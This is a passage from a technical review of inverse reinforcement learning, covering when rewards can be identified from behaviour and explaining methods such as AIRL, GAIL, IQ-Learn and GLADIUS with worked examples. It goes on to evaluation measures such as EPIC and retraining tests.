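One remedy is to assume the reward of a *reference action* in every state. Applying the formula for r(s, a) to that action then gives |S| equations for the |S| unknown values. Because β is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution, and the rewards of all the other actions follow from it. In the example, if the observer knows that the reward is 0 for turning right, for L and for R, then the reward for turning left must be 1.

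Economists often set the reference payoff to zero, as Lee and colleagues did for readers who stop reading a serial. This is harmless if the true payoff is the same in every state, but if it varies, the method returns a shaped reward instead of the true one. For the serial, this means assuming that whatever readers do instead is equally attractive at every chapter. The reading record can't be used to test this assumption, because each assumption about the reference payoff yields a reward that fits the behaviour equally well.

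Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In any state, the log odds between two actions then depend only on how good their destinations are:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β (E[V(s′) | a] − E[V(s′) | b])

Cao and colleagues work out when these comparisons determine the reward up to a constant. When outcomes are certain, link two states if the demonstrator can reach either of them in one step from the same place. The comparisons are sufficient if chains of such links connect all the states. (Adversarial IRL, a method in the next section, relies on a result of this kind.)

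This assumption is partly testable, since many policies don't fit any state-only reward. But a wrong assumption can pass the test. In the left-right trip, a state-only reward can fit the behaviour perfectly, but it must make L worth 1.11 more than R. That reward predicts that the demonstrator will turn right 73 per cent of the time after the swap, but she will actually turn left 73 per cent of the time.

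### The same reward in different surroundings

An observer can avoid assuming any reward values by watching someone pursue the same reward under two sets of dynamics. In the left-right trip, let a be the reward for turning left minus the reward for turning right, and let b be the discounted reward at L minus the discounted reward at R. The log odds of turning left are a + b in the original layout and a − b after the swap. If the demonstrator turns left 73 per cent of the time in both layouts, the log odds are 1 both times, so a is 1 and b is 0. The shaped reward has a = −0.8 and b = 1.8, so behaviour in the second layout rules it out.

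In general, each environment gives its own formula for the reward, with its own policy and unknown values. Setting the formulas from two environments equal produces |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough. In terms of the reward shaping described in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are not enough if a nontrivial shaping of the reward in the first and another in the second produce the same new reward.

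In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into one that a computer can check. It uses the *rank* of a set of linear equations, which is the number of independent equations. The rank must be 2|S| − 1, one less than the number of unknowns, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour. In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. They also extended the condition to more than two demonstrators. Two demonstrators who differ only in their discount factors can also be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, as they were on a grid of 100 squares.

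The condition is easy to meet in simulation, but applying it to people requires strong assumptions. Drivers in two cities may want different things, and it would be hard to find two people who have the same reward but whose degrees of patience are known and different. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one demonstrator as her surroundings change. For a commuter, roadworks could provide the second environment, if her preferences stay the same and she has had time to learn the new delays.

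Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an *exogenous* variable, one that changes independently of the demonstrator's actions and of the other variables, such as the weather. The commuter may enjoy sunshine, but she can't bring it about, so her enjoyment of sunshine for its own sake never affects her choice of road. An observer can ignore this enjoyment when predicting her route, but it matters to someone who wants to know what she values, and it would matter for a machine that could control the weather.

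Rolland and colleagues conclude that a partly recovered reward still gives the right policy in a new environment exactly when observing a demonstrator there would not rule out any more candidate rewards. They tested this on a grid where random wind pushes the demonstrator. After four demonstrators with different wind patterns, further ones added no information about the reward. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a new wind pattern.

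A deadline can replace the second environment. A demonstrator with one step left chooses differently from one with ten, even though the reward is the same, so each number of remaining steps supplies new equations. According to Cao and colleagues, Kuno Kim and colleagues analysed this case in 2021 for deterministic dynamics. The demonstrator must be able to reach every state from the start in the same number of steps. A knight on a chessboard fails this condition because every move takes it to a square of the other colour. An extra reward for every black square wouldn't affect its moves, since it visits black squares at the same times whichever moves it makes.

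Cao and colleagues extended the result to uncertain outcomes, provided the actions in each state have sufficiently varied effects. The observer has to know the deadline and the reward the demonstrator receives at the end, and needs many separate records of behaviour to estimate a different policy for each number of steps remaining.

### When the data are limited

All these results assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how misleading this assumption can be, using the example of a demonstrator who moves between two rooms and wants to be in room 1. In the first building, her actions don't affect which room she enters next. In the second, one action in room 0 slightly raises her chance of staying there, and her actions otherwise make no difference.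 This slight effect is enough to satisfy the rank condition.

Suppose the small amount is one percentage point and the discount factor is 0.9. She then takes that action 49.8 per cent of the time, while someone who wanted to be in room 0 would take it 50.2 per cent of the time. The observer would need about 200,000 recorded choices for her frequency to be even two standard errors from 50 per cent. With fewer, he may well recover the opposite of her reward. In a third building, where actions largely determine the next room, a machine trained on the reversed reward would head for the room she wants to avoid.

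Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The rewards that fit one environment form a flat surface, those that fit another form a second, and the true reward lies where the two cross. With limited data, the estimated position of each surface has some error. A small error barely moves the crossing if the surfaces meet at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are almost parallel. In their bound, the loss in a new environment is inversely proportional to sin²(θ/2), where θ is the relevant angle between the surfaces.

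The other constants in the bound are very large. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one of them is 4¹², or about 17 million. The bound covers the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether it can be tightened. In their simulations on a windy grid, with between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each of two demonstrators, recovered rewards transferred better when the angle between the two environments was larger. They also prove that a reward recovered from a single environment transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original, so a reward inferred from a commuter's behaviour may still roughly apply in slightly heavier traffic.

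If observers can choose the environments, they can avoid nearly parallel ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for settings such as a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's friction or mass costs little but a skilled operator is expensive. The method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where the policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It produced equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested. It assumes a known list of features and a known level of noise, although an extension allows for demonstrators who depart from the model. The method is of little use when observers cannot change the environment,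 as when they study commuters in a city.

### Assuming that the reward is simple

The ambiguity grows if the reward can change over time, because a separate reward for each of T steps has T|S| free parameters instead of |S|. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by looking for the simplest reward that reproduces the policy, under either of two definitions of simplicity.

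The first sense is sparsity, meaning that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as some constant reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. The second sense is low rank, meaning that the reward at every step is a mixture of the same few features, with weights that change over time. The algorithm looks for both the features and the weights, so nobody needs to list the features beforehand.

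Both assumptions are reasonable for a delivery driver who switches from speed to fuel economy once her parcels are delivered, but less so for someone whose tastes drift a little every day. Even when the number of changes is right, several constant rewards may explain the behaviour in the same period. The result is then one of the simplest explanations, but it may not be the true one.

### Keeping every compatible reward

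An observer who distrusts all these assumptions can keep the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, but must still decide what to do when conditions change. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they make that decision. Some pick an arbitrary reward from the set, which works if the choice is lucky. Others choose the policy whose worst result across the set is least bad, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. A third group minimises the average loss.

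Lazzati and Metelli prefer to use the set's *centroid*, or average reward. As in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, the best policy for the average reward has the smallest average loss. The set has no outer limit, so its average depends on where one cuts it off. Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 still makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli choose the boundary to remove that bias, and derive a formula for the centroid.

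In the left-right trip, behaviour in the original layout shows only that a + b = 1. If every split with a and b between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, both average 0.5, so averaging over the splits gives an even chance of turning left or right after the swap. This summarises the evidence accurately but is not much use as a forecast.

More demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, even if none of them is very good. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues set a limit on how far each demonstrator's total reward may fall short of the best possible. They discard any reward under which a demonstrator exceeds her limit. Each new demonstrator can only remove rewards, and is certain to remove some if she does enough that nobody did before and her limit is tight enough. They prove that the set can come close to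 the one an ideal demonstrator would give, provided the demonstrators together show a wide enough range of behaviour.

The method depends on someone knowing the limits, because a limit that is too strict can eliminate the true reward and one that is too loose eliminates very little. No limit eliminates a constant reward, which makes all behaviour equally good, so the method needs another rule to exclude it. For similar reasons, the Bayesian audits of language models described later in this report keep a distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate.

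### What a richer reward does to these results

A reward is much easier to identify if it is assumed to depend on only a few features. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The model has 400 states and 20 levels of investment, so an unrestricted reward consists of 8,000 numbers. Two demonstrators were not enough to identify it, because the equations had a rank of 552 and identification required 799. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the same two demonstrators were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

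If a neural network can assign any reward to any state and action, the reward is again unrestricted, and many rewards fit the same policy. Extra parameters let the network represent more rewards but add no information about the policy. The reward it learns depends on its initial parameters, its training procedure and any penalties its designers add. The theorems about reference actions and pairs of environments still hold because they don't depend on a list of features. But their requirements become harder to meet as the number of states grows, since the observer must either know the payoff of a reference action in every state or estimate two policies precisely in every state.

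The problem gets worse if the reward can also depend on which outcome follows an action. Without the toll, the commuter's reward for joining the motorway was −20 when it was clear and −50 on the one day in five when it was jammed, an average of −26. Her behaviour would be the same if the reward were −26 in both cases, or 0 for a clear road and −130 for a jam. If jams then become as common as clear roads, these three rewards average −35, −26 and −65. The reward for the back road is still −30, so the motorway is the better choice under the second reward but not under the other two.

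Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When an action's outcome probabilities change, rewards that fit the original behaviour can give it any average payoff under the new probabilities. After seeing the commuter choose under two frequencies of jams, the observer could forecast her response to a third, but an action with 100 possible outcomes may require observations under 100 different sets of probabilities.

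Potential shaping is less harmful with such a reward. If the potential is taken at the state the demonstrator actually reaches, rather than averaged under the old dynamics, the shaping terms cancel under any dynamics. In the left-right trip, turning left would give a reward of −0.8 only when it led to L, and the swap would no longer mislead anyone. Forecasts that hold under unchanged dynamics, such as the response to a known bonus, do so however rich the reward is.

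Rolland and colleagues could be sure that output, capital and investment were the right three features because the reward in their model was built from them. When nobody designed the reward, no one can be sure which features are the right ones.

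## How can a method learn a reward whose features nobody has listed?

A neural network can replace the list of features by computing the reward from a raw description of each state. Nobody then has to decide in advance that, for example, only travel time and distance on unpaved roads matter when choosing a route. Behaviour alone does not determine which reward the network learns, so the result depends on choices that researchers still make by hand, such as the network's architecture, a penalty during training or a rule about what the reward may depend on.

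Planning is also harder for a robot arm than on a road map, because the arm moves through a continuum of positions rather than a fixed set of junctions, and nobody knows its dynamics exactly.

### A network in place of the weights

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) kept the maximum entropy method and changed only how the program updates the reward.

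In the three-route example, the first forward pass sends a third of the drivers down each route, but the observed shares are 70, 25 and 5 per cent. The prediction is 37 percentage points too low for the main road, 8 too high for the farm track and 28 too high for the ring road. These differences show how the reward of each route should change to make the observed choices more probable. Multiplying them by the routes' minutes and unpaved kilometres gives (−1, −0.25), the same gradient as before. With a network, the program instead multiplies them by the effect of each internal weight on each reward, which it computes by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Each round has four stages:

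1. The network computes a reward for every state.
2. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for those rewards.
3. A forward pass predicts how often the demonstrator visits each state.
4. The program subtracts the predicted visits from the observed ones and backpropagates the difference.

The old weighted sum is a network with a single layer, and deeper networks can represent rewards that it cannot. One test world is a grid of red and blue squares. A square's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine squares in the block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. No colour in any one position is good or bad in itself, so nine separate weights cannot express the rule, but the network learned it.

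In that test the network received all nine colours as inputs. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried giving it only the colour of each square, with convolutional filters that combine information from neighbouring squares. This version needed more demonstrations because it had to learn that the neighbouring squares mattered.

The researcher still decides how far the filters reach, which limits how far away an object can be and still affect the reward. The network also can't learn that the commuter is afraid of lorries if the map doesn't record lorries. The reward depends only on the state, and a penalty discourages large network weights. The method needs known dynamics and a complete planning pass in every round, so it suits grids and maps better than robots.

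### Sampling instead of planning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, dropped both requirements. In their version of the maximum entropy model, a whole trajectory τ has probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where R(τ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. (They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Computing Z exactly requires planning, so they estimate it from trajectories that the robot tries:

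Z ≈ average of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

Here q(τ) is the probability that the robot's current policy produces τ. Dividing by q corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others, a technique called importance sampling.

The estimate is correct on average for any policy that has some chance of taking every route, but it can be very unreliable. For the three routes, the fitted rewards make exp(R) proportional to 14, 5 and 1, so we can take Z to be 20. Suppose the sampling policy takes the main road and the farm track 10 per cent of the time each and the ring road 80 per cent. A single sample gives an estimate of 140, 50 or 1.25. These average 20 over many samples, but there is about a one in three chance that five samples all take the ring road, which gives an estimate of 1.25. If the policy takes the routes 70, 25 and 5 per cent of the time, every sample gives exactly 20.

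The best policy for sampling is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Finn and colleagues approach it gradually. The robot tries a few trajectories, five at a time in their simulated tests. The program updates the reward using all the trajectories so far, improves the policy slightly, and repeats, so it doesn't need a complete plan before each reward update. A limit on how much the policy may change at each step keeps it from adapting too closely to a poor early reward.

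The program has to include the demonstrations among the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise the network can keep raising the reward of the demonstrated trajectories without raising the estimate of Z, and the training objective is unbounded.

The networks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, and the simulated tasks had only 20 to 32 demonstrations, so the method relies heavily on penalties. One penalises abrupt changes in the slope of the reward along a trajectory. Another encourages the reward to rise throughout a demonstration. This suits placing a plate in a rack but not stirring a pot, which has no final position to approach. Finn and colleagues also set the penalty on motor effort by hand, so the method never estimated how much effort mattered. They supplied the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target and, for one task, a separately trained vision system. When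 they tried to learn the reward directly from image pixels, there were too many possible rewards for the method to succeed.

For complex movements, the recovered rewards tended to explain behaviour only near the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues point out that one can discard the reward and keep the policy trained alongside it. This is sensible if the aim is just to perform a task, such as getting almonds into a cup, but it gives up the main advantages of learning a reward.

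### A classifier as a temporary reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) ask why anyone who only wants to imitate should learn a reward. They describe behaviour by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. They prove that if the reward is unrestricted and carries no penalty, fitting it by maximum causal entropy and then training a policy on it reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly, so the reward serves only to enforce this match.

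Matching the demonstrated behavior exactly is a bad goal when data are limited, because most combinations of state and action never appear in the record and the learner would have to avoid all of them. A penalty on the reward determines which mismatches the method tolerates. Ho and Ermon show that listing features is also such a penalty, which is infinite for every reward that isn't an allowed combination of those features.

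The penalty they propose leads to a contest between two networks, known as GAIL. One is the learner's policy. The other, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the demonstrator instead of the learner. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round.) In each round, the learner acts, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour alongside the demonstrations, and the policy takes a limited step towards actions with a higher D. The best possible discriminator is

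D(s, a) = demonstrator's frequency / (demonstrator's frequency + learner's frequency)

If the learner starts by picking each of the three routes equally often, D is 0.68 for the main road, 0.43 for the farm track and 0.13 for the ring road, so the learner shifts towards the main road. If it overshoots and takes the main road 90 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each, D becomes 0.44 for the main road and 0.83 for the farm track. The learner now receives more reward for the farm track, although the drivers still prefer the main road, because D measures how rarely the learner takes a route compared with the drivers rather than how much the drivers prefer it.

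Once the learner matches the drivers, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for every route. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the finished discriminator useless as a reward. A new policy trained on it would earn the same reward whatever it did.

GAIL needs no list of features, but the researcher still chooses the discriminator's inputs and architecture and how strongly to encourage varied behaviour. The learner also needs about as much practice as it would if it knew the true reward. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) classifies GAIL and its many successors separately from IRL, which seems right because they produce a policy but no lasting reward.

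### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues keep the contest but build a reward into the discriminator. Their method, adversarial IRL or AIRL, uses

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where f is a network and π is the learner's policy, whose probabilities the program knows. The learner trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so it maximises f plus a bonus for entropy, as in the maximum entropy model.

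When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is again 0.5, but this now requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s), so f ends up at −0.36, −1.39 and −3.00 for the three routes. This reward lasts, but it is the log-policy reward from the previous section, which only restates the behaviour. Fu and colleagues found that such a reward encouraged a new learner to copy the old behaviour even after a change in the surroundings made that behaviour useless.

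They therefore split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + β h(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the part of the log-policy reward that comes from the values of future states. The network g can then represent the reward for the state itself. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and all the states are connected by the chains of links described in the previous section.

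The first condition fails in the left-right trip, so AIRL could return the misleading state-only reward from the previous section. A careful choice of states can sometimes make the condition hold. For example, an observer could treat the tolled stretch of motorway as a separate state and attach the toll to it.

The commuter's motorway doesn't meet the second condition. Her probability of joining the motorway is the same whether the road turns out to be clear or jammed, so D can be 0.5 in both cases only if f is also the same in both. That would require h to give a clear road and a jam equal values, although they differ by 30 minutes. No choice of g and h is exactly right, and training finds some compromise. Fu and colleagues interpret f in this case as a noisy estimate based on a single outcome. They did recover the true reward in a small simulated problem with randomly drawn transition probabilities,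 so the method can succeed outside its guarantee, but we can't tell from the theory when it will.

Adversarial methods can support some counterfactual predictions, although Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) conclude in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that they cannot, because they recover a reward only up to shaping. If the three conditions hold, the version with g(s) removes the shaping, and some forecasts, such as the response to a known bonus, are correct even with a shaped reward. The guarantee no longer holds if g also depends on actions, but excluding actions may misrepresent a demonstrator who cares about them.

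### Practising from the demonstrator's states

Guided cost learning, GAIL and AIRL avoid exact planning, but the learner has to find good behaviour by trial and error, which can be very slow. Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard procedure as an inefficient way to solve a game. An adversary looks for a reward under which the demonstrator outscores the learner, and the learner responds by solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

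Suppose a route has 20 junctions with two exits each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the destination and earns a reward. A learner that always starts at the beginning faces about a million possible routes. Demonstrations show which junctions lead to the destination, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner from states that the demonstrator visited. It can begin at the last junction, then move back one junction at a time, using what it has learned to complete the route. Trying both exits at each junction takes 40 attempts. The same approach speeds up a broad class of methods, including maximum entropy IRL and GAIL.

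This method requires resetting the learner to any state from the record, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a real car in traffic. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and Wu (2024) avoid these resets by training the learner on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrator's. They prove that in each round the learner only has to compete with the demonstrator, rather than find the best possible policy for every candidate reward, so it wastes less time on behaviour very unlike the demonstrator's.

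Both approaches make it easier to find a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator. They provide no new information about the reward, so every ambiguity from the previous section remains.

### Learning values and reading off the reward

Trial and error is avoidable altogether if the network represents Q(s, a), the soft value of each action, instead of the reward. The softmax formula turns Q into a policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation turns it into a reward:

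r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Any Q that the network produces is automatically the solution of the planning problem for some reward. The program can adjust Q directly and never has to plan. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, do this by maximising

average of φ(r(s, a)) over the demonstrations − (1 − β) V(start)

The first term favours a high reward for what the demonstrator did. The second penalises a high value at the start, which stops the program from rating everything highly. The function φ(x) = x − x²/4α discourages large rewards, but less strongly when α is large. When the values can be any numbers, this objective has a single peak, and the method avoids the failures that can occur when two networks are trained against each other. Garg and colleagues report that the method requires adding about 15 lines of code to a standard reinforcement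 learning program.

The choice of φ also determines which of the many compatible rewards the method returns. In the left-right trip, if the penalty is very weak, it returns the compatible reward whose square has the smallest average over the demonstrated steps.

| | True reward | Reward with the smallest average square |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 1 | 0.14 |
| Turning right | 0 | −0.38 |
| L | 0 | 0.14 |
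| R | 0 | −0.38 |
| Probability of turning left | 73% | 73% |
| Probability of turning left if L and R swap places | 73% | 51% |

Squaring penalizes one large reward more than several small ones, so the penalty divides the credit between the turn and the destination. Nothing in the behaviour supports that division. Garg and colleagues also offer penalties that bound the reward or make it smooth, and each would divide the credit differently. They acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the dynamics and so do not transfer easily. They also describe a version whose reward depends only on the state.

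Kang and colleagues criticise methods of this type because the estimated Q may not satisfy the Bellman equation, which would make a reward computed from it invalid. But any Q satisfies the equation for the reward computed from it. The criticism does apply if part of the reward is already known, because the IQ-Learn objective doesn't make the computed reward agree with the known part.

GLADIUS, the method Kang and colleagues propose, requires someone to specify the reward of a reference action in every state, as in the economists' solution to the identification problem. It then looks for a Q-function that satisfies the Bellman equation for the reference action and whose softmax policy makes the observed choices probable. Behavioural cloning only has to make the observed choices probable, so Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering a reward.

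The second requirement is difficult to check when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose joining the motorway is the reference action, with a known reward of 0, and the drive afterwards is worth −20 if the road is clear (80% of days) and −50 if it is jammed (20%). Ignoring discounting, the correct Q is −26. But each day's record contains only one outcome, which differs from −26 by 6 on clear days and by 24 on jammed ones. The average squared error is therefore 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 576 = 144, even though Q is correct. A program that minimised this error could reduce it by wrongly making the values of clear and jammed roads closer.

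GLADIUS has a second network, ζ, to remove this error. Kang's lecture note sets out the procedure:

1. Adjust ζ(s, a) to predict the value of the next state, using the next states in the record.
2. Adjust Q to make the observed choices more probable and to reduce the corrected Bellman error for the reference action.
3. Repeat both steps, then read off the reward as Q(s, a) − β ζ(s, a).

In the motorway example, ζ learns to predict −26, and its average squared error is also 144. Subtracting this from the first error leaves zero, as it should for a correct Q. The program therefore never has to estimate the probability of each outcome, which would be infeasible with very many states.

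Kang and colleagues prove that the training converges to the right answer even when the reward is not a weighted sum of features. They show that any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many observations. The result covers only states that the demonstrator reaches, and she must have a nonzero probability of taking every action in each of them.

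With a reward recovered in this way, researchers can forecast the effect of a higher toll by including it in the rewards and training a new policy on the same recorded observations. If the toll makes jams rarer, they still have to model the new traffic.

### Structure from a language model

A demonstration shows how to do a task but not which details mattered. If a robot carries a cup past a laptop in every demonstration, its path may depend on the laptop, the table edge or neither. *Masked IRL* (2026) gets this information from a spoken or written instruction, such as "stay away from the laptop". A language model turns the instruction into a mask that marks each component of the state as relevant or irrelevant. The method then trains the reward network to give the same output when only irrelevant components change. If the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstrations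 to clarify it.

The mask works like a list of features for a single task, except that a language model makes the list from a person's instruction. The demonstrations still determine how the reward depends on the remaining components. A wrong mask could train the network to ignore something the demonstrator cared about. The method can also only choose among components already included in the state description.

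*GRACE* (2025) replaces the reward network with program code. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and an evolutionary search tests them against demonstrations, keeps the better ones and has the model revise them. A person can read, run and correct the resulting program. For the commuter, it might subtract the minutes and the toll from the reward, and subtract more if there are lorries on the road ahead.

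Someone reading that program could ask her whether lorries really bother her, which is hard to do with thousands of network weights. But readable code can be wrong in the same ways as a network. A line that rewards reaching L and a line that rewards turning left fit the left-right trip equally well, and a language model is likely to write whichever is more natural given its training text. This tendency acts as a prior over rewards, much like the one in the Bayesian method, but nobody has written it down.

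## How well do these methods recover rewards that researchers wrote themselves?

Researchers usually test a method by training a demonstrator, which most papers call the "expert", on a reward they wrote. They hide that reward from the method, then compare it with the reward the method infers. Fu and colleagues tested adversarial IRL (AIRL) this way.

Many of these tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple bodies learn to move. The bodies include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. Researchers use several measures of how well a method recovers the reward, and a method can do very well on one and fail another.

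### Return, retraining and distance

The easiest measure is the *return* of the learner that adversarial methods train alongside the reward, which is the total true reward the learner earns when it acts. With 50 demonstrations of the Ant, AIRL's learner had an average return of 1,239, compared with 1,538 for the expert and 1,359 for GAIL's learner. On HalfCheetah, AIRL's learner slightly outscored the expert, by 1,840 to 1,811. But GAIL scored well on the Ant without producing a usable reward, so a high return doesn't show that a method has recovered one.

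The retraining test is stricter, because a new policy has to learn from scratch on the recovered reward. Researchers then measure the policy's return under the true reward. They can also train a control policy on the true reward, which shows the return the training algorithm could have achieved if the recovered reward had been perfect.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a correct reward fails the retraining test if the training algorithm can't optimise it, and that a wrong reward can pass if the test environment never exposes the error. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on it goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst option.

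They therefore proposed comparing the two rewards directly, using a distance called EPIC. EPIC first removes any potential shaping. If m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s and m̄ is the average of m over all states, the corrected reward is

r(s, a, s′) − m(s) + β m(s′) − β m̄

Suppose there are two places, home and work, and a person receives a reward of 1 for every move that ends at work. We can shape this reward with a potential of 2 at work and 0 at home, using a discount factor of 0.9.

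| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Home to work | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Work to home | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Work to work | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards across a chosen set of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The distance can reveal differences that retraining misses. On a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards with the same best route, one of which had a steep penalty next to that route. Retraining would show no difference as long as every move succeeds, but the EPIC distance is 0.27, and the best routes differ once the demonstrator can slip.

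EPIC's own weakness is that someone must choose the set of moves. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this by building a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.00005 on moves recorded from an expert, which never goes near that spot, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random moves.

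Mirage and four learned rewards were tested in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Returns are negative, so returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance, mixed moves | Learner trained alongside | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to samples of the true reward | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
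| Fitted to comparisons of trajectories | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, depends on state only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, depends on state and action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both versions of AIRL succeeded when judged by the learner trained alongside the reward, but failed badly when judged by retraining, even in the original maze. The distances agree with the retraining results here, but only because the set of moves was broad enough.

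The result for state-only AIRL also conflicts with what Fu and colleagues reported for the same maze. In their experiments, it was the only method whose rewards consistently trained new policies to reach the goal after the wall moved. Differences in code may explain the disagreement, since these methods are very sensitive to implementation details.

Later work found other problems with EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the correction step evaluates a learned reward on moves unlike any it was trained on, where its values are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound", meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. For example, suppose two rewards for the commuter share a large term that depends on whether the motorway turns out clear or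 jammed, and that averages zero at today's frequencies. One reward also slightly favours the motorway, and the other the back road. The shared term makes the rewards highly correlated, so the EPIC distance between them is small even though the best road is different under each. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on the loss, but it grows with the size of the rewards, so it would be too loose to help here.

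### Small grids, a damaged ant and a racing game

The best results come from very small problems. Fu and colleagues generated random problems with 16 states and four actions, in which every action in one particular state gave a reward of 1 and all other rewards were 0. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. When they redrew the transition probabilities, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal. The version whose reward could also depend on actions learned a shaped reward instead, and a policy trained on it barely beat random choice after the change. The successful version had a correct assumption built in, since the true reward depended only on the state.

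In their best-known experiment, they inferred a reward from an ordinary Ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward.

| What the damaged ant used | Average return |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on a reward from adversarial guided cost learning | about −44 |
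| Old policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about moving forwards rather than about particular leg movements. But the ant scored only about 41 per cent of what it did when trained on the true reward.

Video games were much harder. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) note that a program receives 28,224 numbers from an Atari screen, compared with 376 from the Humanoid. Game rewards also change abruptly, since a shot either hits or misses. Tucker and colleagues adapted AIRL to images and gave it eight demonstrations from an expert trained on the game's real score.

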